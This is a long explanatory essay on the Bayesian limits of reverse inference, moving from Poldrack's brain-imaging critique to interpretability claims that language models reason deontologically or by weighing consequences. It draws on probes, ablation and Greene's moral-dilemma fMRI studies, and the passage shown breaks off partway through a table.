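# Reverse inference about moral reasoning in language models

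## What reverse inference is, and what it means to say that a model reasons deontologically

Reverse inference means concluding that a particular mental process took place because some part of a system was active. The term comes from brain imaging, where researchers watch a brain region respond while a volunteer does a task and infer what the volunteer was thinking or feeling. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make the same kind of inference when they record what a model computes and then describe the computation in psychological terms. Some of those terms come from moral philosophy, where reasoning is called deontological if the verdict is reached because the act respects or breaks a duty, right or rule, and consequentialist if it is reached because of the act's outcomes.

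Suppose a user asks a model to write to a customer and say that a heater passed a safety test that nobody ran. The model refuses. A researcher who recorded the numbers the model computed while responding finds that one direction in them (roughly, a pattern that can be more or less strongly present) was active during the refusal. She knows from earlier work that this direction is active when the model processes passages about duties and promises, so she concludes that the model was following a duty not to lie.

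She may be right. But the direction might also have been active because the user's request mentioned company rules, or because refusals share a formal tone with passages about duty. It might even have been active without affecting the answer.

### From process to activity, and back

In forward inference, a researcher manipulates a process and observes which activity follows. For example, an imaging researcher might have volunteers read sentences in one condition and look at meaningless symbols in another, then see which brain regions differ in activity. The result has the form "if process X is engaged, then area Z is active". *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes this as the usual kind of inference from such data. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) uses the term more narrowly, to mean using qualitatively different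 patterns of activity to decide between two theories of how people perform a task. The wider meaning is the natural counterpart of reverse inference.

Reverse inference starts from the activity. Poldrack sets it out in three steps, which carry over to the heater case as follows:

1. During this refusal, direction D was active.
2. On earlier occasions, when duty-based reasoning was supposedly going on, D was active.
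3. Therefore duty-based reasoning was going on during this refusal.

Read as a deduction, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is to infer P from "if P, then Q" and Q. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, uses a stock example. If Francis Bacon had written *Hamlet*, he would have been a great writer. He was a great writer, but it does not follow that he wrote *Hamlet*. Everyone sees the mistake because they know the conclusion is false. When the conclusion is plausible, as with a brain region and fear, readers accept the same argument. Bernard then imagines a second experiment, in which the "fear" region also responds to the sound of a child laughing. This result is consistent with "if fear, then activity", but it refutes the converse, "if activity, then fear", which the reverse inference needed.

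The argument would be valid if D were active only when the model was reasoning from duty. To establish that, a researcher would have to rule out everything else that might activate D, across all the kinds of text a model can process. The original conditional does support a different valid deduction. If duty-based reasoning always activates D, and D is inactive, then the model was not reasoning from duty. But a finite set of earlier observations cannot guarantee that duty-based reasoning always activates D.

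The word "supposedly" in the second step (Poldrack writes "putatively") marks an earlier weakness. An experimenter controls the task and only assumes that it engages the process. This is a large assumption to make about a language model. A researcher who gives the model passages about promises and obligations controls what the text is about, but the model may not reason from duty while processing it. If it doesn't, then D was never tied to duty-based reasoning.

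Reverse inference can still be useful, because an observation can make a hypothesis more probable without proving it. Poldrack's critique concerns how much more probable. His warning bears directly on ethics, since *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) makes the same criticism of the psychologist Joshua Greene's imaging studies of moral dilemmas.

### Duties and outcomes

Consequentialists judge a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. Utilitarianism, the main form of the view, measures those states of affairs by welfare. Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. In the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are wrong however good their effects (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

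The two views imply different verdicts in a case that philosophers call Transplant. Five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. A sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, has compatible organs, and a surgeon could save the five by killing him. If the killing would stay secret and the five would recover fully, classic utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should operate, since five lives contain more welfare than one. A deontologist answers that the surgeon may not kill an innocent person, however many lives that would save.

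Deontologists and utilitarians both say that an ordinary lie, such as one told to escape a moment's embarrassment, is wrong. Immanuel Kant, in his 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie, holds that everyone has "the strictest duty to truthfulness" in statements they cannot avoid making, whether or not harm follows. John Stuart Mill, in the chapter *What Utilitarianism Is* of his *Utilitarianism* (1861), objects to the convenient lie because it weakens people's trust in one another's word, and social well-being depends on that trust. If a lie did no damage to trust, Mill's objection would no longer apply, but Kant's would. Both philosophers would recommend that a model refuse to lie about a heater, so the refusal alone doesn't show which considerations would change the model's verdict.

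The wording of an argument also doesn't always show whether it is deontological or consequentialist. Cambridge University Press' *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) points out that Kant's 1797 essay on lying is an exercise in the philosophy of law, and that Kant argues there from the threat a right to lie would pose to the possibility of contracts. That sounds much like Mill's consequentialism, yet according to Timmermann, the duty not to lie is Kant's prime example of a strict obligation. Anyone who sorted moral texts by whether they mention harmful effects could easily misclassify this essay as consequentialist.

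What a finding about a model could mean depends partly on what counts as consequentialist. A consequentialist can refuse to operate in Transplant on the grounds that a killing is a worse event than a death, or that the surgeon should give special weight to killings the surgeon commits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* reports that some philosophers argue any plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form. So a refusal in Transplant is evidence against classic utilitarian reasoning, but it is compatible with many other forms of consequentialism.

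The other complication is that a criterion of rightness differs from a decision procedure. A criterion states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing. Most consequentialists offer their theory only as a criterion. An agent might do the most good by following a simple rule against lying and never calculating outcomes. The claim that a model *reasons* deontologically is about its decision procedure. A model that applies "do not lie" without regard to outcomes reasons deontologically in this sense, even if its developers picked the rule because they expected good outcomes from it.

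### The inside of a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token should come next. It does this in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain in which a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) gives the numbers at layer l, and the numbers at the last layer are the output. These numbers are the model's activations. Each position in a layer's list of numbers is a neuron.

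Neurons often respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*), and those that do are poor units of explanation, so researchers also look for directions. The list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text varies, such as formality, and it is written as a list of weights v. To measure how strongly a direction is present in activations h, researchers multiply each activation by its weight and add the results, which gives h · v. A direction is "active" when this sum is large.

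A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. They label texts by, for instance, whether they mention a rule, record the model's activations on each text, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights of a successful probe give a direction in activation space.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to closely reconstruct each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction in the set is called a feature, and researchers usually name it after training by looking at the texts that make it active. Another sparse autoencoder may divide the same activations into different features.

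With these methods a researcher observes the model and leaves its computation alone. Three others change the computation while it runs:

- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the output. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
- Patching takes two runs of the model, for instance one on a request for a lie and one on a request for the truth, and copies activations from one run into the other. If the answer moves, the copied activations carried something that mattered to it.
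- Ablation removes or neutralises a component or direction to see what changes. For a direction v of length one, the researcher can replace h with h − (h · v)v, which leaves everything except the part of h that lies along v.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The model reasons deontologically" can express any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Matching.* Over a stated set of cases, the model's verdicts agree with those that a stated moral theory gives.
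2. *Registering.* From the activations at some point in the model, one can tell whether the text mentions rules or outcomes.
3. *Use.* That information affects the verdict: if one changes it inside the model and holds the rest fixed, the verdict, or its probability, changes.
4. *Computation.* The model computes the verdict by applying a rule or by weighing outcomes. To apply a rule is to determine whether the act falls under it and to let that settle the verdict. To weigh outcomes is to attach values to what each option would bring about and to let the comparison settle it.

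Claim 1 concerns behaviour, so one can test it without examining the model's internals. How much the results show depends on the test cases. If every case is a convenient lie, a model could match both Kant and Mill perfectly, so the results would not distinguish between them. Even well-chosen cases don't establish how the model reached its verdicts. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) points out that an output does not by itself show which internal features produced it or whether ethically relevant information drove the decision. Claim 1 is only about what Joshua May, in an article by the UAB Reporter (2026), calls moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs. He separates this from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

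Claim 2 is about what an observer can recover. Joshi and colleagues illustrate its limits with refusals. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute the refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. Moral reasoning calls for additional caution because the label usually describes how the question is worded, and a question can be full of talk about obligations while the answer depends on something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists, as one of the field's persistent errors, measuring how well a concept can be decoded and reporting that the network computes it.

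To reach Claim 3, the researcher has to show that the model uses the information, not just that the information is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from neuroscience. Showing use requires an intervention. In the heater case, she could ablate D and see whether the model writes the letter. A positive result would hold only for the prompts she tried and the kind of edit she made. If she measured an average effect over many prompts, she also wouldn't know whether D mattered in this one refusal, which is what her conclusion was about.

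Claim 4 is much stronger than Claim 3, because both moral theories use both kinds of information. To apply a rule against killing, one has to know whether an act will cause a death. A utilitarian deciding whether to break a promise needs to know that somebody made one, since the person who relied on it may suffer. Removing information about deaths could therefore change the verdict of a system that only applies rules, and removing information about promises could change the verdict of a system that only weighs outcomes. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. The word "policy" might also make a refusal more likely simply because the two often occur together in the model's training text. In that case, rule information would affect the verdict without the model applying any rule.

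To support Claim 4, a researcher has to say which operation the model is thought to perform and work out what would follow if it did. If the model weighs outcomes, raising the number of people saved should at some point change the verdict, and the model should contain internal quantities that track the value of each option and feed into a comparison. If it applies an exceptionless rule, the number of people saved should make no difference, while a change that takes the act outside the rule's scope should reverse the verdict at once. Hu and colleagues recommend making predictions like these, including about which quantities an intervention should leave unchanged.

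Claim 4 can also be true when Claim 1 is false. A model could weigh outcomes but misjudge what would happen, so that its verdicts matched no consequentialist theory. Or Claim 4 could be false for both kinds of reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues stress that people and models often solve the same problem in different ways, and a model might reach its moral verdicts by a route that neither Kant nor Mill describes. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adopts the term "facsimile problem" for the worry that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer appears to express.

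## How base rates and selectivity set the strength of the inference

Poldrack introduces the arithmetic behind reverse inference with the example of clouds, which make rain more probable but don't guarantee it. Suppose that out of every 100 days, 20 are rainy and 30 are cloudy, including all the rainy ones. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 20/30, or about 0.67. This probability depends on how many dry days are cloudy. If 60 dry days were cloudy instead of 10, it would drop to 20/80, or 0.25, even though every rainy day would still be cloudy.

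In the heater case, the researcher would likewise need to know how often the model reasons from duty and how often direction D is active when it doesn't.

### Bayes' theorem and the Bayes factor

Let C be the claim that a process took place, and A the observation that the associated activity occurred. Forward inference gives P(A | C), the probability of the activity given the process. A reverse inference requires P(C | A), the probability of the process given the activity. By the definition of conditional probability,

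P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A).

The top of this fraction equals P(A | C) × P(C). The bottom has two parts, because the activity can occur with the process or without it. Writing ¬C for "the process did not take place" gives Bayes' theorem in the form that Poldrack uses:

P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | ¬C) P(¬C)].

P(C | A) is the posterior, the probability of the process given the activity. P(C) is the prior, its probability before seeing the activity. Poldrack points out that the prior always depends on the task, since language processing is more probable in a volunteer who is reading than in one who is tapping a finger. A researcher who knows nothing specific about the task might use the base rate of the process, which is how often it occurs overall. P(A | C) is the hit rate and P(A | ¬C) is the false-alarm rate. The denominator is P(A), the base rate of the activation.

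The roles of these quantities are easier to see in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing the theorem for C by the same theorem for ¬C cancels P(A) and leaves

P(C | A) / P(¬C | A) = [P(A | C) / P(A | ¬C)] × [P(C) / P(¬C)].

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it measures the selectivity of the activation: how much more likely the activation is with the process than without it. (Poldrack's own wording compares process-specific activation with activation across all tasks. That ratio shifts with how common the process is, whereas the Bayes factor does not.)

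A high hit rate alone therefore proves little. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani quote an example from Tal Yarkoni, who created a large database of brain-imaging results. Suppose difficult working-memory tasks activate part of the prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. If tasks involving pain, emotion and recognition also activate it about 80% of the time, the Bayes factor is 1, and seeing the activation should not change our estimate of how likely it is that the task involved working memory.

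### The evidence from Broca's area

Poldrack estimated the strength of a textbook inference, that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates language processing. He used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 comparisons of brain activity between two conditions, drawn from 749 papers. He searched for comparisons with activation inside a 20 mm wide cube around a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed the sounds and the meanings of words.

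| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activation in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The hit rate is 166/869, or 19.1%, and the false-alarm rate is 199/2,353, or 8.5%. Their ratio, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. So one of the best-known associations in neuroscience supports only a weak reverse inference, at least in this database and with a cube of this size.

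The posterior probability that a comparison involved language depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.5, the odds go from 1 to 2.3, and the posterior is 0.69. With a prior of 0.1, the odds go from 1/9 to about 1/4, and the posterior is only 0.20. Using the database's share of language comparisons as the prior (869/3,222, or 0.27) gives a posterior of 0.45. This last figure also follows directly from the table, since 166 of the 365 comparisons with activation, slightly less than half, were language comparisons.

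Poldrack reports a figure of 0.69, but he also explains why it may make reverse inference look stronger than it is. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task did not directly manipulate the process they want to infer, such as when they try to explain activity in an unexpected region. The prior is relatively low in those cases.

The same table also shows that a lack of activation is only weak evidence against language. The cube was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others, so inactivity multiplies the odds of language by about 0.88. Deducing "no process" from "no activity" is valid only if the process always produces the activity, so that deduction can't be made here.

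Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior falls from 0.82 for the smallest cube to 0.63 for the largest. A larger cube includes more tissue that responds to other things, so the false-alarm rate grows faster than the hit rate. The 4 mm cube presumably contains fewer reported activations, which would make its Bayes factor less certain. Researchers who mention "Broca's area" often mean a region of about 20,000 cubic millimetres, two and a half times the volume of the 20 mm cube, so Poldrack expects many ordinary reverse inferences to have low selectivity.

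A high base rate of activation also caps the posterior. Since P(A | C) cannot exceed 1, P(C | A) cannot exceed P(C)/P(A). Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes a claim that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at pictures of him, based on increased activity in their insula. If, for illustration, the insula were active in a fifth of all experiments and disgust occurred in one in fifty, insula activity would make disgust at most 10% probable, even if disgust activated the insula every time.

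### Coarse labels and borrowed base rates

The BrainMap counts are only as good as the database's labels. The database sorts cognition into broad categories such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning, with a few subdivisions (language splits into spelling, sound, meaning, speech and syntax). Poldrack regards these categories as much too coarse for current psychology and unlikely to match how the mind is organised. Reasoning has no subdivisions, so deontological and consequentialist reasoning would fall under the same label and couldn't be compared.

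Labels also describe experiments rather than the mental processes that the inference concerns. If volunteers silently named the pictures in a "non-language" experiment, and the cube responded to the naming, this counts as a false alarm in the table and makes the region look less selective than it is. In a talk described in UC Irvine's *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), Roskies, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and that forward inference is more problematic than neuroscientists recognise, since both depend on having the right list of mental processes. If a category such as "reasoning" lumps several processes together, then P(A | C) is an average over them and may describe none of them well.

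Later databases are larger, but their labels are still crude. Yarkoni's Neurosynth covers more than 14,000 studies. As Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, software tags each article with the terms that occur in it at high frequency, then compares the reported activations of articles that use a term with those of articles that don't. The software therefore uses the presence of a word as a proxy for the presence of a process. Calzavarini and Cevolani note that it cannot tell one type of memory from another.

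In 2015 the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region many researchers associate with conflict and attention, is selective for pain. They compared four kinds of process at eight points in the region, and pain had the highest z-score at every point. Yarkoni objected that a z-score in NeuroSynth is a transformed p-value. It measures how confident one can be that a term and a region have some association, however small. With enough studies, a Bayes factor barely above 1 can produce a high z-score.

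Pain occurs in 3.5% of the studies in NeuroSynth and memory in 16%, but the software gives every term a prior of 0.5 by default. Using the actual base rates can change which hypothesis is more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activity at some point in the brain had a Bayes factor of 4 for pain and 2 for memory. With the default prior, the posteriors would be 0.80 for pain and 0.67 for memory. With the base rates as priors, they would be 0.13 for pain and 0.28 for memory. The Bayes factor measures how much the observation changes the odds of a hypothesis, and the posterior is the hypothesis's probability afterward. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that neuroscientists use both to measure the strength of a reverse inference without discussing how they relate.

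Using the actual frequencies would not settle the matter either, because they reflect what researchers choose to study. Imaging papers mention memory four or five times as often as pain, but this does not show that people remember things that much more often than they feel pain. Yarkoni concluded that pain-related claims based on activity in this region are worth almost nothing. Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic because the field has hardly begun to work out how to compare rival explanations. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic, which only requires anyone who reports a posterior to state the prior as well.

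### Rival hypotheses, single tasks and abduction

The philosopher Edouard Machery, as Calzavarini and Cevolani report, proposes a "likelihoodist" version of reverse inference that avoids the argument over priors by not using them. It compares two specific hypotheses, C₁ and C₂, by the ratio P(A | C₁)/P(A | C₂). If the activation is five times as likely under C₁ as under C₂, it favours C₁ by a factor of five, whatever anyone believed beforehand. A region that takes part in many processes can still be useful here if its activation is more likely under one of the two hypotheses than the other.

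This suits a question such as whether a model applied a rule or weighed outcomes, but the ratio doesn't account for explanations outside the comparison. In the heater case, D might be three times as likely to be active when the model applies a rule as when it weighs outcomes, and even more likely when it merely reproduces the formal tone of past refusals. If the model was reproducing that tone, the comparison would still favour rule-following, which would be the wrong conclusion. Philosophers call this the problem of choosing the best of a bad lot. Yarkoni raised a form of it against the pain study, whose main analysis compared pain with only three other groups of terms.

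Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, keeps Bayes' theorem but estimates every quantity within a single task. If T is the task, the Bayes factor becomes P(A | C, T)/P(A | ¬C, T), so the region's activations in unrelated tasks no longer count as false alarms. This makes sense if the meaning of an activation varies with context. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017) suggest that it does in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*. They note that activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, may mean one thing during language comprehension and another when a person regulates an emotion or holds back a response.

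Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepts Hutzler's analysis but doubts that it applies to much of what researchers do, because they almost always use reverse inference in tasks where they don't know what to expect, and rarely have earlier data from a very similar task. He never called reverse inference wholly fallacious, he says, and he dislikes the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which reviewers had begun to use against papers. His objection to Hutzler is about practice in brain imaging. It has less force for language models, because someone who wants to interpret D in a refusal to lie to a customer can write thousands of similar requests and measure D on all of them.

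A third defence, which Poldrack mentioned in his original article, treats reverse inference as abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish two uses. In strong reverse inference, researchers accept the best available explanation as probably true, as Lieberman and Eisenberger did with pain. In weak reverse inference, they only select a hypothesis to test. Poldrack endorsed the weak use in 2011, when he called reverse inference a useful way to generate hypotheses, especially when it is based on real data rather than an informal reading of the literature.

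Weak reverse inference can suggest a process that was missing from the list of candidates. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe work by Genon and colleagues on the left dorsal premotor cortex. In BrainMap, one part of this region was associated with explicit long-term memory, imagining objects or scenes, and deception. No existing category covered all three, so Genon and colleagues proposed that the area contributes something more basic, which they called sequential processing. Similarly, a direction that seems to track duty in a language model might actually track something that promises, regulations and cooking instructions have in common. A Bayes factor of 2 may be enough to suggest such a hypothesis, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a model follows duties.

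### Decoding

Researchers try to increase selectivity by decoding patterns of activity instead of looking at single regions. In multivariate pattern analysis, they scan volunteers during two or more tasks, divide the brain images into small volumes called voxels, and train a classifier to identify the task from the activity of many voxels at once. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains that researchers hope decoding can provide evidence that a response is specific to the process of interest, because a standard imaging analysis shows only which areas respond to a manipulation.

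In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Del Pinal and Nathan distinguish inferences based on where activity occurs from those based on its pattern. They regard pattern-based inference as a new solution to the old problem. A classifier learns the patterns from data gathered in the same experiment, so researchers don't have to assume in advance what any region does or pool results from unrelated studies.

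A decoder's output is still an observation with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and it can be weak evidence. In a 2013 experiment by Soon and colleagues, volunteers chose freely whether to add or subtract. A decoder could predict their choice from activity in two brain regions with 59% accuracy, four seconds before they became aware of having decided. The experimenters took this as evidence of an unconscious intention. If the decoder was equally accurate for both operations, its output had a Bayes factor of 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4, which is lower than the figure for Broca's area and language.

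The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf raises the more basic objection, which would apply even to a very accurate decoder. *What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) separates predictive reverse inference, which treats activity as a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which also holds that the activity carries out the process. Activity that reliably accompanies a process can be an excellent predictor of it while contributing nothing to it, just as a blood test can indicate diabetes without measuring its cause. He thinks many decoding studies make functional claims on evidence that supports only predictive ones.

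Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, gives several reasons why high accuracy doesn't close this gap. Classifiers use whatever helps. If two tasks require different button presses, a classifier can tell them apart from motor activity that has nothing to do with the thinking the experimenter cares about. The weights it learns can also mislead. Suppose region 1 records a task-related signal s plus twice some background noise n, and region 2 records only n. The classifier can recover the signal perfectly by computing

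(s + 2n) − 2 × n = s.

Region 2 contains no information about the task on its own, yet it gets twice the weight of region 1. Weiskopf cites a published demonstration of this effect and adds that weights can change when researchers retrain the same classifier. In one study, the settings that gave the best accuracy, about 72%, produced maps of important voxels that were not reproducible. Settings that produced more reproducible maps gave accuracy close to chance.

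His most telling example brings back the problem that decoding was supposed to solve. Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in part of the parietal lobe, and it was right about 70% of the time. They then applied it, unchanged, to volunteers doing arithmetic. It labelled 61% of additions "rightward" and 49% of subtractions "leftward". The same pattern could therefore be a sign of an eye movement, of some part of mental addition, or of a more abstract operation that both involve. (As evidence for addition over subtraction it was also very weak, since the classifier labelled 51% of subtractions "rightward" too, for a Bayes factor of 1.2.)

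Even people who build decoders accept a version of this point. Varoquaux writes that a typical decoder can rarely support broad reverse inferences because its training data come from one study, which samples only a few aspects of cognition. Weiskopf still thinks decoding can identify a good place to look for an explanation if many different classifiers agree on which activity matters and that activity is also related to behaviour.

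His argument carries over to language models with little change. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multivariate pattern analysis, with a model's activations in place of voxels. An accurate probe for moral content therefore supports a predictive inference, but a functional inference needs further evidence. Hu and colleagues report that, in artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Similarly, a large Bayes factor makes it more probable that a process took place, but it does not measure how much the direction contributed to the verdict.

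### A direction in a language model

Here is how the formula applies to a model, with invented numbers throughout. A researcher has 1,000 prompts that all contain a rule. In 200 of them the rule decides the model's verdict, and in the other 800 the prompt only mentions it. Direction D is active on 95% of the prompts where the rule decides (190 prompts) and on 30% of those where it is only mentioned (240 prompts). D is thus active on 430 prompts, and the rule decides the verdict in 190 of them:

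P(rule decides | D active) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.19/0.43 ≈ 0.44.

So if she took the direction's activity as proof of rule-following, she would be wrong more often than right, even though the direction almost never misses a case of it. Changing one number at a time shows which one weakens the inference most.

| Active when rule decides | Active when rule is only mentioned | Prior | Bayes factor | Posterior |
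|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 19 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.14 |

Catching the last few cases of rule-following barely raises the posterior, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 30% to 5% nearly doubles it. The last two rows matter for anyone who tests a direction on a balanced set of prompts, half with the process and half without. If the rule determines only one verdict in twenty when people use the model, a posterior of 0.76 on the test set falls to 0.14 in use, even though D's hit rate and false alarm rate are unchanged.

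She might do better by combining directions, as Poldrack suggests for networks of brain regions. Suppose a second direction, E, has the same rates as D. If D and E respond independently, both when the rule decides and when it is only mentioned, their Bayes factors multiply to about 10, and the posterior rises from 0.44 to about 0.71 when both are active. If E is active on exactly the same prompts as D, it adds no evidence. Two directions that both respond to the word "must" will be closer to this case than to independence.

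Some of this is much easier to measure in a model than in a brain. The researcher can read the activations exactly, without scanner noise, and run as many prompts as she can write or generate. With 10,000 prompts of the right kind, the standard error of a 30% false-alarm rate is less than half a percentage point. She can also build comparison systems that have no counterpart in brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. It reports that, in a test using 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on the random network still predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy. If a direction looks equally selective in a random copy, its selectivity is very unlikely to come from moral reasoning that the model learned.

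Even with plenty of prompts, researchers still have to decide which ones belong in the comparison. "The process did not take place" covers many situations, and the false-alarm rate is an average over them, weighted by how common each one is. If D is active on 5% of recipes and 60% of polite refusals that cite company policy, comparing rule-governed verdicts with recipes gives a Bayes factor of 19, and comparing them with policy refusals gives 1.6. For the heater letter, policy refusals are clearly the relevant comparison. For "text in general", no comparison is clearly the relevant one, because nobody has a list of everything a model might read with the right frequency for each item.

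The labels are the harder problem, because the calculation assumed that someone knew in which 200 prompts the rule decided the verdict, and no independent record of this exists. Brain imaging has the same difficulty in principle, but few people doubt that reading a sentence involves language, and psychologists can look for support in behaviour, such as the response times that Greene and colleagues collected while scanning people who were judging moral dilemmas. With models, people disagree about what would count as applying a rule. A researcher could still use behaviour, for example by labelling a verdict "rule decides" only if it responds to changes in outcomes and scope as an exceptionless rule would. Her Bayes factor would then apply to verdicts that respond this way, and she would need a separate argument that they come from applying a rule.

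If the labelling errors are random, they make D look less selective than it is. Suppose that half the prompts she labels "rule decides" really only mention the rule, and that the rule really decides in a tenth of those she labels "only mentioned". With the original rates of 95% and 30%, she would measure 62.5% and 36.5%, and the Bayes factor would appear to be 1.7 instead of 3.2.

Labeling errors that depend on a prompt's wording are worse, because they can make D look selective for rule-following when it isn't. Suppose D responds only to emphatic language about rules, and is active on 95% of prompts that contain it and 5% of those that don't. A researcher who labels prompts by their wording will measure a Bayes factor of 19. But if emphatic language is equally common whether or not the rule decides the verdict, the true Bayes factor for rule-following is 1, and D's activity doesn't change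 the probability that the model is following the rule. Testing more prompts with the same labels would make the estimate of 19 more precise without correcting it.

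## Brain imaging of moral judgment

Psychologists inferred styles of moral reasoning from brain activity long before anyone tried it with language models. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001), Joshua Greene and four colleagues scanned volunteers who were judging moral dilemmas, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Calzavarini and Cevolani mention these experiments as a well-known use of reverse inference. Greene's group later developed the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian ones.

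### The switch and the footbridge

The 2001 study started from the puzzle of why people judge two similar dilemmas differently. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should divert it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say you shouldn't, although in both cases acting kills one person and saves five.

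Most people approve of diverting the trolley even if the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. In this version, the person on the side track is not merely in the way. Diverting the trolley uses that person as a means, as pushing uses the stranger, so a Kantian objection to using people as means doesn't explain why most people judge the two cases differently. Greene and his colleagues doubted that any readily accessible set of principles captured these intuitions. They proposed instead that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch.

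To test this, they needed many dilemmas of each kind, because fMRI data are too noisy to compare just two. They wrote 60, including non-moral ones such as whether to take a bus or a train. Two coders classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. They classed all other moral dilemmas as "impersonal". The personal set included the footbridge, a version of Transplant, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set included the switch, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy expected to cause more deaths than its alternatives.

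In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates judged every proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and both angular gyri were more active for personal dilemmas than for the others. Earlier studies had linked each of these areas to emotion. Areas in the right middle frontal gyrus and the parietal lobes that earlier studies had linked to working memory were less active for personal dilemmas, although the frontal result did not replicate in the second experiment.

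Greene's group compared kinds of dilemma in its 2001 experiments. Its next study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), also compared volunteers' different answers to personal dilemmas. One such dilemma asks whether to smother your crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find and kill you, the baby and others. When volunteers approved of such acts, their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active than when they disapproved. The anterior cingulate cortex, which other researchers had linked to conflict between responses, was more active in difficult personal dilemmas than in easy ones. The group concluded that people who approve are using abstract reasoning and cognitive control to override an emotional response.

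### The steps from regions to moral theories

The argument for the dual-process theory depends on several reverse inferences, some of them from behaviour. Poldrack points out that inferences from behaviour have the same problem as those from brain imaging, since a response time or a choice can also have more than one mental cause.

| Observation | Conclusion | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| "Emotion" areas are more active for personal dilemmas | Personal dilemmas engage emotion more | Reverse inference from activity |
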